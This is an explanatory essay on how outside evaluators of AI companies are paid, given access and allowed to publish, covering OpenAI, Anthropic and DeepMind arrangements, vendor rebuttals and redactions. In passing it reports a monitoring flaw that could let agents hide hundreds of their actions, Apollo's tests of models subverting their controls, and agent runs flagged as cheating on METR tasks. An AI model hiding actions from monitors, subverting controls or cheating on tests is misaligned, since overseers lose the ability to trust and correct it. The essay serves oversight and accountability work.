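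OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out a policy of offering assessors money or subsidised computing that never depends on their results. That rules out the worst arrangement, but the timing of payment can also put pressure on assessors. If Brightmoor owes Lanternlist half of a $100,000 fee on "acceptance" of the final report, it can hold back $50,000 while it argues about the wording. It would be better to pay the full fee before testing starts, or to set a date for the second payment that applies whether or not the vendor approves the report.

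Finally, a vendor that owns the results can decide which ones readers see. In its response to a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey, OpenAI said it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". That wording lets the vendor judge what is relevant. A vendor that commissions three assessments and publishes only the most favorable one benefits in the same way as a company that publishes only its best private score on Arena. The evaluator therefore needs its own right to publish, including the right to say that it reached no conclusion. In February 2026, for example, Apollo Research listed its work on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and said it had declined to give any formal assessment, which would have been harder under a contract that promised a verdict.

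### What OpenAI agreed with its four assessors

OpenAI had let outsiders in before it signed its agreements of November 2026. Mother Jones reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident first got two days on site and eventually six. (Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies.)

Between July 21 and August 11, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. The researchers had an escort and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had patched the ones that affected its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. The Straits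 Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* adds that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions.

The November agreements are more generous in some respects. They cover four organisations, and the work differs a lot between them.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Notable terms |
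|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR proposed; a broader study of monitoring still depends on agreement about scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site; both sides intend a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027 |
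| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Main audience is OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish findings |

Apollo has the most detailed public terms. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its team will ask whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI will provide relevant code, datasets and training-run results, and will let the team query versions of a model saved partway through training. But this access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says that OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but not merely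 because it is unfavourable.

That last promise is useful but hard to enforce. Only OpenAI knows everything it has withheld and why, and a document that contains trade secrets can also be embarrassing. A log of refused requests, with a reason for each, would at least let Apollo notice a pattern in the refusals.

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If someone else approaches the team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This rule would discourage the people an assessor most needs to hear from, such as an engineer who thinks a safety problem is being ignored, because management would learn of the conversation in advance. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom say they were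 dismissed over their contact with evaluators.

Apollo can publish what approved employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including evidence behind a conclusion, and Apollo can explain how the removal affects what readers can judge. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these terms in the newsletter thezvi.

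Suppose an engineer says that the monitoring system was switched off for a weekend in October, and the logs for that weekend fall outside the agreed period. If OpenAI confirmed the statement, Apollo would publish it. If OpenAI refused, readers would learn that it had declined to attest to something, and roughly how much it mattered, but perhaps not what it was. Attestation has a legitimate use, because employees can be mistaken or can mention a secret without realising it. A fairer version would give OpenAI a deadline and require it to say whether it thinks the statement is false or only confidential.

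Apollo calls its right to describe such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. This right is the clearest improvement on the summer exercise, in which METR and Redwood could not independently reveal what OpenAI had cut. It also helps readers judge a report, since one with 2 refused attestations on minor points deserves more trust than one with 15 on the central question. According to Mowshowitz, Transluce has a different restriction and won't be able to share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

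Goodfire's role looks closer to consulting. It will help OpenAI debug training runs, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI's researchers are Goodfire's primary audience. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. That interest is another tie to weigh alongside Anthropic's investment in Goodfire. The work may well make models safer, but if Goodfire helps fix a training run and later assesses the result, it will partly be assessing its own work.

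### Altman's pledge and the reaction

On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. Many safety researchers, including Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that OpenAI's November programme fell well short of that promise. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurances, defended the programme.

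| What an employee could normally do | Critics' complaint | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Read internal discussions | Nobody has access to the company's Slack messages, says Von Arx | Assessors get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for key safety claims, says Ahmad |
| Talk to colleagues | Only two assessors seem able to interview staff, and OpenAI approves the names | Assessors can ask to talk to others, and can seek official statements about what they learn informally |
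| Follow a problem into another team's work | Scopes are narrow, and nobody checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments | No standards exist for embedded evaluation, and OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time |

The critics are right about the pledge. A person who can't read the company's messages, needs approval to talk to most colleagues and leaves after six weeks does not have access like an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment was less expansive than METR had proposed. Mikita Balesni, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, recalled watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?"

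OpenAI's answer is a better defence of the pilots than of the promise. AI companies worry that evaluators could carry secrets to competitors, and years of staff messages contain much private information unrelated to safety. But partial access to Slack is also possible. Assessors could read the channels of the safety and training teams, or search them under supervision for agreed terms, with a record of any message OpenAI held back.

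The lack of standards is also a weaker excuse than it sounds, because two proposals appeared within ten days of Altman's pledge. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 18 called for access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees, candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff, and direct communication with the company's board. It would allow redaction only temporarily and only to protect specified interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Three days later, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. OpenAI's pilots meet some of these conditions, but a six-week visit falls far short of continuous assessment.

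Narrow terms could also limit what assessors can conclude. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that researchers at Nightingale thought OpenAI's limits on access might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. If that happens, Apollo should publish "could not determine" for each affected question, because readers and reporters tend to treat the absence of a bad finding as a pass.

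### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's arrangements

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a large commercial firm. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, would test models and safeguards, observe training, speak directly to employees and check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised the evaluators access comparable to an employee's. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, the partnership is not exclusive, so Accenture can work for other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators.

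Faculty's stated scope is much broader than that of any OpenAI assessor, and it includes the compliance check that critics found missing at OpenAI. Faculty is less independent, because Anthropic picked Accenture, pays it directly and has other business with it. Readers will also have to judge Faculty's promised access by what Faculty publishes, since Anthropic said that many details of embedded evaluation were still undecided.

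METR, a useful check on this arrangement, would take part using its own money, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. But in November METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development, which alarmed people in the field. If Faculty and METR study the same question and disagree, readers will learn more than they would from either assessment alone.

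Google DeepMind paid outside groups to look for problems in some of its Gemini models. Its own staff then rated how serious the results were and wrote the published account. The outside testers may have been entirely free to choose their methods, but they did not make the final judgment about what their results meant.

Severity ratings depend heavily on judgement. Suppose testers report 40 harmful answers and rate 12 of them as serious, but the vendor's staff accept only 4 as serious. The vendor could then report that outside testing found 4 serious problems, without inventing or hiding any test. The vendor's staff know things that outsiders don't, such as whether a safety filter would have blocked an answer in the finished product. The simplest remedy is for testers to record their own ratings first, and for the vendor to publish both sets with its reasons for any change. Testers should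 also be free to publish their own reports.

### HireVue and FrontierMath

Two earlier cases show what can go wrong when these terms are loose. HireVue sells employers video interviews and automated tests for screening job applicants. It commissioned an audit from O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing, a firm founded by Cathy O'Neil, a well-known critic of harmful algorithms. In January 2021 HireVue publicised the audit's conclusion that the company's assessments "work as advertised" on fairness and bias.

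In *Independent auditors are struggling to hold AI companies accountable* (2021), Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, objected mainly to the publicity around the HireVue audit, which made a limited finding sound like approval of the company's assessments in general. The auditors had examined only tests for early-career candidates, not the products that had drawn most of the criticism, including HireVue's analysis of applicants' faces, which the company was dropping at the time. An auditor can protect itself with a clause that requires the vendor to state the audit's scope whenever it quotes the result and lets the auditor publicly correct any misuse.

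FrontierMath tests mathematical ability rather than safety, but a vendor's ownership of a safety test would raise the same problem. The research group Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024 as a set of very hard, unpublished problems, on which the leading models scored under 2 percent. On December 20 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 percent. Epoch disclosed the same day that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. It later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about OpenAI's role.

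Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch kept back a separate set of problems for independent checks.

When Epoch tested the released o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10 percent. That does not show that OpenAI cheated, because the released model differed from the December version, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and the two tests covered different sets of problems. But the secrecy reduced trust in both organisations even if the original score was fair, because outsiders could not tell whether the gap came from an unfair advantage or from these differences. Epoch could have avoided much of this by insisting on immediate disclosure, a written ban on training on the problems, and a set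 of problems that OpenAI never saw.

### How much sponsorship changes findings in medicine

AI evaluation is too new for anyone to have compared hundreds of commissioned and independent assessments, but medicine has a long record of such comparisons. The best summary is a Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which covers 75 papers comparing manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other sponsors.

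| Comparison | Ratio, sponsored to other studies | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Agreement between results and conclusions | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

If 50% of independent studies had favourable results, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of sponsored studies did. If 50% of independent studies had favourable conclusions, a ratio of 1.34 would mean that 67% of sponsored studies did. The third ratio suggests that some of the bias arises after the data are collected, when researchers decide how to describe them.

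Reviewers found no difference between sponsored and other studies on most standard signs of bias, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who got which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the usual quality checks could not explain the difference in results. A company can, for instance, run an otherwise excellent trial that compares its drug with a weak competitor or a poorly chosen dose.

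The ratios don't measure bias alone, because companies may sponsor studies of products that they already have good reason to think will work, and the studies differed a lot in subject and design. The ratios are also based on counts of favourable findings, so a reader can't use them to work out how many points to take off a single AI safety score. They can still help a reader decide what to check. Sponsors of medical research seem to get the running of the study right, so the choice of comparison and the wording of the conclusion deserve at least as much attention as whether an evaluator ran 400 prompts correctly.

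### Separating commissioned work from public ratings

Many raters want to sell private evaluations and also publish ratings, as Arena does. Separating the two means keeping the staff, money and decisions for paid work apart from those for public ratings. Each of these separations addresses a different way the paid work could influence the ratings.

If different staff handle client relations and scoring, the person who has promised Brightmoor a good working relationship doesn't score its chatbot. A separate budget means that the ratings team doesn't lose money when a client leaves, and nobody on the team should receive a bonus based on commissioned sales. A sales director who approves the final grade can undo these safeguards, so the person who approves public grades should not manage client accounts, and should record the reason for any late change.

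A commissioned report also needs a specific label that readers can't miss, such as "Brightmoor requested and paid for this assessment, chose its scope and excluded the voice mode." The label should list any access the vendor refused. The rater should avoid the letter scale it uses for public ratings, because people will compare a commissioned B with an ordinary B even when the two came from very different tests.

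Selling advice to rated companies creates another problem. If Lanternlist tells Brightmoor how to redesign its filter and then gives the filter a D, it has criticised its own advice. US lawmakers acted on this concern after the collapse of Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million in 2000 for auditing the company and $27 million for other work.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars auditors of listed companies from selling their audit clients certain services, including bookkeeping, the design of financial information systems, valuations, internal auditing and management work. Auditors may still provide tax advice and some other services if the client's audit committee approves them beforehand. The restrictions apply client by client, so a firm can audit one company and advise another. AI raters could copy this approach quite easily. A rater that helps debug a training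 run would not grade the resulting model, but it could grade models from developers it hasn't advised.

The European Union regulates a business more like AI rating. ESG ratings grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters, and investors often buy them from firms that also sell advice. Under Regulation 2024/3005, which has applied since July 2026, a legal entity that provides ESG ratings may not also offer consulting, credit ratings or audits. It may carry out some other activities if it keeps them clearly separate from its ratings and has safeguards against conflicts of interest. But a sister company in the same group can still sell consulting, which leaves the group with an interest in the client.

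British regulators asked the four largest accounting firms to run their audit practices as separate businesses by mid-2024, with their own oversight boards, and to base audit partners' pay on audit work. The pay change removes a direct personal reward for helping to sell consulting, but the firms still own both the audit and consulting businesses.

Common ownership matters most when both units serve the same customer. Suppose Lanternlist moves its paid work into a new company, Lanternlist Advisory, with its own staff and office. Brightmoor pays Advisory $200,000 a year, and a low public grade would make it 30 percentage points more likely to leave. The ratings team loses nothing directly if Brightmoor leaves, but an honest D would cost the owner of both companies an expected $60,000 a year in revenue. The owner also appoints the head of ratings and sets next year's budget. The two teams don't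 have to exchange messages, because the grade is public and the labels on Advisory's reports identify its customers.

The owner can reduce this pressure by fixing the ratings budget for several years and letting an outside board appoint and dismiss the head of ratings. A cap on what the group earns from any one vendor also helps. If Lanternlist's group has $2 million in revenue and a cap of 5 percent, Brightmoor can pay it no more than $100,000, and the expected loss from a D falls to $30,000.

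A cap on the share of revenue from any one customer is harder to keep when a rater can sell to only a handful of leading AI companies. A rater with four large customers and no other income would earn an average of 25 percent of its revenue from each. It could let an unrelated rater grade its customers, or it could stop publishing grades for companies that commission its work.

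## Handling the vendor's reply to a draft grade

Even a rater that keeps its paid work separate from its ratings will hear from vendors before it publishes, since most want to see a draft grade. There are good reasons to show it to them. Some rebuttal channels let the vendor add a paragraph beside the grade, while others let it veto the whole report.

### From a paragraph to a veto

The table runs from the form of reply that gives the vendor the least power to the one that gives it the most.

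| Form of reply | What the vendor can do | What it is good for | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rebuttal | Put its reply beside a grade that the reply does not change | Letting readers see that the vendor disagrees, and why | Many readers see only the grade |
| Factual check | Point out wrong names, dates, versions or settings | Catching plain mistakes | The vendor reports only the mistakes that hurt it |
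| New evidence | Supply documents or statements that the rater did not have | Filling gaps in the public record | The rater may have no way to verify it |
| Retest after a fix | Change the product and ask for another test | Getting problems fixed | The vendor may fix only what the test covers |
| Appeal | Ask someone other than the first grader to reconsider | Correcting poor judgement | Vendors with more staff appeal more often |
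| Redaction | Remove text from the report, usually for confidentiality | Protecting trade secrets and private data | The evidence for a finding disappears |
| Approval of the text | Stop all or part of the report from appearing | Little that redaction cannot do | Unwelcome findings never reach readers |

The vendor's power increases most when it can redact the report rather than only appeal the grade. After considering an appeal in full, the rater can still publish what it thinks is right. But if the vendor can cut text or withhold approval, it decides what readers see, and they may not know that anything is missing.

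### Why raters should listen

Raters make mistakes, and some are expensive, as NSS Labs found with its incomplete test of CrowdStrike's Falcon.

Vendors also know things about their products that outsiders can't find out. In November 2025, about a week into METR's testing of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the version it had supplied and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR based its main results on runs made after the warning. Without the warning, METR might have published results from a faulty version.

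A vendor's answers can also fill gaps in the evidence. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions for its review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and received answers, according to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Sometimes the vendor also revises its document. Anthropic revised its 2025 report on sabotage risk while METR was reviewing it, and METR revised its review, according to *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

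A rater often has to take a vendor's new evidence on trust. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR listed the assurances it had received from OpenAI, including one that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It said it had not verified these assurances and was assuming they were true. This lets readers who doubt OpenAI see which conclusions depend on its assurances.

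### How correct corrections can bias a score

A rater can accept only valid corrections and still end up with a less accurate score. Suppose it marks a product on 100 pass/fail items. The product truly passes 50 of them, but the rater marks 5 of those as fails and 5 of the real fails as passes. The errors cancel, so the draft score is still the correct 50.

The vendor sees the draft and contests only the fails. The rater corrects the 5 that it marked wrongly, which raises the score to 55. Each correction is right, but the total is now too high because it still includes the 5 undeserved passes. The vendor has also contested the 45 items that its product really did fail. If the rater wrongly gives way on 20 percent of those, the score rises another 9 points to 64. An equally good product from a vendor that doesn't reply stays at 50.

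The same sum works for other products. Let p be the share of items that the product truly passes, e the rater's error rate, and c the share of correctly marked fails that the rater wrongly concedes:

draft score = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

score after the reply = p + (1 − p)e + c(1 − p)(1 − e)

In the second line, the first term counts all the vendor's real passes, the second counts the undeserved passes that nobody contested, and the third counts the rater's wrong concessions. With e at 10 percent and c at 20 percent, three products would score as follows.

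| Items truly passed | Draft score | After valid corrections only | After wrong concessions as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26 | 28 | 42 |
| 50 | 50 | 55 | 64 |
| 90 | 82 | 91 | 93 |

The vendor's reply makes the best product's score more accurate, moving it from 8 points too low to 3 points too high. The worst product ends up with more than double the score it deserves, because its vendor has so many fails to dispute. This kind of reply channel is therefore most accurate for the products that least need scrutiny, and it makes dangerous products look closer to safe ones than they are.

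METR ran into the same problem without any vendor disputing the result. It measures an AI agent's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. While checking failed runs for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR found 7 tasks that were broken or unclear. Dropping them raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR kept the lower figure as its main result and called the check "a highly biased procedure" because it had looked only at failures.

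It had also looked for mistakes in the other direction. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, staff confirmed 14, and METR counted those as failures. That lowered the estimate by about an hour. Had METR counted the cheating as success and also dropped the 7 tasks, it would have reported about 5 hours 15 minutes, nearly twice its main figure, from the same set of runs. (A longer horizon means a more capable agent, not a safer one, so a vendor might prefer either answer.)

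METR's check also suggests a partial remedy. When METR dropped the same 7 tasks for the earlier GPT-5, that model's time horizon rose by about 28 percent too, so the comparison between the models hardly changed. A one-sided correction distorts a ranking much less if the evaluator applies it to every product, including those whose makers never complained.

### Company responses in two indexes

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers out of 100 for how much they disclose about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes how the companies' role in the index has grown. For the first edition, in 2023, the researchers scored ten companies from public documents and sent them the scores to rebut before publishing the results. In 2024 they asked companies to write reports about themselves, and 14 did.

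Through the reports, companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. The average score rose from 37 to 58, and three developers (AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer) got about half their points from new disclosures. For a transparency index, this is largely what a reply is supposed to achieve, because a company that publishes something new has become more transparent. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a safety rating, because a company doesn't improve its safeguards by describing them more fully.

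In 2025 Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies for their index. Six companies sent no report, so the researchers gathered the evidence on those six themselves. They found that companies which write their own reports and engage more with the index score considerably higher, which they attribute largely to effort. The three lowest scorers (Mistral, Midjourney and xAI) were among the six, but so was Anthropic, which finished in the middle group with Google and OpenAI. Companies that are already open may also be more willing to fill in a report, so the whole difference can't be credited to the replies.

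The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index surveys companies before its experts grade them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey for the July 2026 edition and took the top five places. Their scores average 1.83 on a scale where a C is worth 2.0 and a D is worth 1.0, compared with 0.58 for the four companies that did not answer.

Answering the survey counts as one of the 37 indicators, but that can't explain such a large difference. Companies with real safety teams have someone to fill in a long questionnaire. Of the two Chinese companies in the middle of the table, Z.ai answered and scored 0.88, while Alibaba Cloud did not answer and scored 0.87. This is only one comparison, but if answering were worth much by itself, Z.ai should have been further ahead, unless it was otherwise the weaker company.

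The Future of Life Institute documents the survey in an appendix, so readers can examine what companies said about themselves. It keeps each expert's grades confidential, which protects the experts from pressure but prevents readers from seeing which answers affected a grade. With each edition, both indexes could also publish how many scores went up and how many went down after a company replied. If 40 went up and none went down, readers would have good reason to suspect a one-sided search.

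### One day's notice in credit ratings

AI raters could borrow a rule that applies to credit rating agencies in the European Union. Regulation 1060/2009, as amended in 2013, requires an agency to tell the company or government it is rating the grade and the main grounds for it at least one full working day before publication, so that the rated party can point out factual errors. The notice must arrive during the rated party's working hours, which stops an agency from sending it late on a Friday for release on Monday morning.

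The rule gives the rated party time to correct mistakes but little time to do anything else, and no right to approve or delay the rating. The agency must also disclose whether it changed the rating after showing it to the rated party, so investors can ask why a BBB became a BBB+.

One day is too short for a vendor to respond to most AI safety reports. A bond issuer knows its own accounts, but a vendor may need several days to work out why its chatbot failed a particular prompt. Longer notice also gives a vendor time to lobby the rater's managers, prepare a publicity campaign or go to court, as CrowdStrike did before NSS published its results. A week is probably enough for a letter grade and two weeks for a long technical report, provided the rater sets the publication date before anyone sees the draft.

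### OpenAI's approval of METR's posts

An issuer can comment on its credit rating but cannot stop publication. OpenAI had more power over METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, because its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before it appeared.

Lucas Sato, who works at METR, later listed what METR had removed from the post. The cuts were details and exact wording from a checklist of assurances OpenAI had given, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had sent to OpenAI on August 1. Sato said none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone.

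The same condition applied to METR's posts on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and, in June 2026, on GPT-5.6 Sol. In both, METR said it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was for confidentiality and would not cover conclusions about safety, but that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluations as robust oversight.

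METR deserves credit for printing the warning, since a reader would not have guessed from the findings alone that OpenAI could have blocked some of them. The posts also show that a company can gain control over publication without paying for it. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it gave OpenAI a right of approval, through a non-disclosure agreement, in return for access.

A vendor's right to approve reports before publication can mislead readers even if the vendor never changes a word. Suppose evaluators finish 20 reports on a vendor's models, 6 of them unfavourable, and the vendor blocks 3 of those 6. Readers see 17 reports, and 18 percent of them are unfavourable instead of 30 percent. Each published report is accurate, and each evaluator can truthfully say that nobody altered its conclusions. There is no sign that OpenAI has blocked a METR report, but readers could rule this out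 only if the evaluator had the right to announce that a report had been blocked.

### The dispute over editorial control

In September 2026, the leading companies promised to let evaluators work inside them and not to interfere with the evaluators' reports. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence".

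Two people with knowledge of the private negotiations, however, told Reuters for an October report that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control as late as October 5. They said the companies were worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. The two people spoke anonymously, so readers can't judge their motives, but Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

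| | Anthropic's answer to Reuters | OpenAI's answer to Reuters |
|---|---|---|
| On the report itself | It did not accurately describe all of Anthropic's discussions with evaluators | OpenAI was not seeking approval over the full text of reports |
| Who controls the findings | Evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish | Assessors should control their own findings |
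| What the company keeps | A right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators | A right to redact confidential information, with evaluators free to disclose whether major redactions were made |

Anthropic confirms in its answer that it keeps a right of approval over new evaluators, so the answer is a weaker denial than it first appears. Its stated reason is that these evaluators are still learning how its models work and building a relationship. Inexperienced evaluators probably make more mistakes, but a factual check would catch those mistakes without giving Anthropic a veto. New evaluators are also the least able to resist pressure, because they have no reputation yet and may badly want a second contract. Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, may fall into this group.

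OpenAI's position is better for readers, but much depends on what counts as "confidential". A person with experience of past dealings told Reuters that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk. For instance, how a company trains its models is both a trade secret and a likely cause of bad behaviour. OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research allows such information to be removed.

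A vendor can also influence a report without using any formal right. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they stood by their findings. But they also said the risk of deterring developers from calling in outside evaluators after serious incidents had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

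Their worry was reasonable, because if a harsh report persuades other companies to investigate their next incident alone, the public may learn less. But readers have trouble correcting for changes of emphasis. Evidence from medicine suggests that sponsors' influence shows partly in how researchers describe their results, and a report that moves its most alarming finding from the first page to the twelfth still contains the same facts. METR and Redwood could have shown readers what changed by publishing the original summary alongside the edited one, with any secrets removed from both.

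### METR's report on Anthropic

The hardest case so far arose on November 5, 2026, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's staff had worked with Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29 and interviewed its employees. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

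METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR said that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. As a result, METR wrote, "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal."

The terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information. In return, METR could freely publish its overall conclusions and say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even so, some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information, according to METR's summary of them, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

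Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, publicly defended the redactions. McCandlish accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but wrote that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive. Publishing them, McCandlish argued, could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

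The argument about a roadmap is serious. If METR had found that a particular way of using AI agents doubled the pace of research, publishing it would help every competitor, including the less careful ones. The weakness is that Anthropic itself decided what to cut. It was about to go public, so it also had strong commercial reasons to protect the same information, and an outsider can't tell how many of the cuts were for safety. McCandlish openly gave both safety and commercial reasons.

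The cuts also hid some of the evidence behind METR's least certain finding. METR saw no bottleneck in computing power, data or algorithms that would slow Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months. This matters a great deal for judging how much time governments have to prepare. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work, and it said it was not confident in the result. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks. Experts therefore had little evidence they could use to check whether METR had missed one.

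METR's freedom to publish its conclusions made a difference. It compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data. METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to NDTV. Under OpenAI's terms for the GPT-5.6 Sol post, the company could have blocked such a sentence because it relied on non-public information.

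Three weeks before the November report came out, Anthropic had agreed to narrower redaction terms for other work by METR. Under an arrangement announced on October 15, METR can publish assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions in areas such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. McCandlish described the November report as separate from the company's programme of embedded evaluators and said that it began well before. Because the listed redaction areas are only examples, Anthropic may still be able to remove most of the key evidence again. The first report under the October arrangement should show whether its terms are better in practice.

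Letting someone else read the original can make redactions more credible. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's own report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and discussed the cuts made for the public version. In the November report, Anthropic had cut METR's text, so a different reader would have to review the cuts. A government institute or a second evaluator could read all 100 pages under the same secrecy rules, then say publicly whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusions and whether each cut protects a real secret.

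### A procedure for draft grades

Few raters handle secrets as sensitive as Anthropic's. A rater that grades chatbots or security products can use a much simpler procedure, which it should publish as part of its method before there is a draft grade to dispute.

The rater should send every vendor its draft on the same day and set the same deadline for replies, say seven days for a short report. If a vendor doesn't reply by then, the rater should assume it has no objection. The publication date should not move unless the rater finds its own error and needs more time to fix it. Otherwise, a vendor could keep sending questions to delay a bad grade until after the school buying season.

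The rater should limit the vendor's reply to facts. Brightmoor can say that Lanternlist tested an old version of its chatbot, misquoted an answer or left a safety setting switched off. It can't bargain over the weights, the grade boundaries or the adjectives. A complaint that a prompt is ambiguous falls in between, because it concerns the test as much as the product. If Lanternlist agrees, it should either drop the prompt for every chatbot in the ranking or keep it for this edition and fix it in the next.

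A second reviewer, who had no part in the first grade and doesn't deal with the vendor, should decide what to change. To make unjustified concessions less likely, the reviewer can first rescore the contested items mixed in with uncontested ones, without knowing which are which, and then read the vendor's arguments. Independent review matters more when the first grader has a tie to the vendor. Kevin Klyman, one of the researchers behind the transparency index, took a job at Google, which the index scores. A colleague independently reviewed his contributions, though he had stopped working on the project by then and the scores were final.

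The rater should then look just as hard for mistakes that helped the vendor. In the Brightmoor case, Lanternlist removed 12 of the 40 failed prompts but never rechecked the 360 passes. If the second reviewer rescored a random 90 of those passes and found 2 that should have been fails, that would suggest about 8 among all 360.

Failure rate after the one-sided correction: 28 ÷ 388 = 7.2 percent (a B)

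Failure rate after both corrections: 36 ÷ 388 = 9.3 percent (a C)

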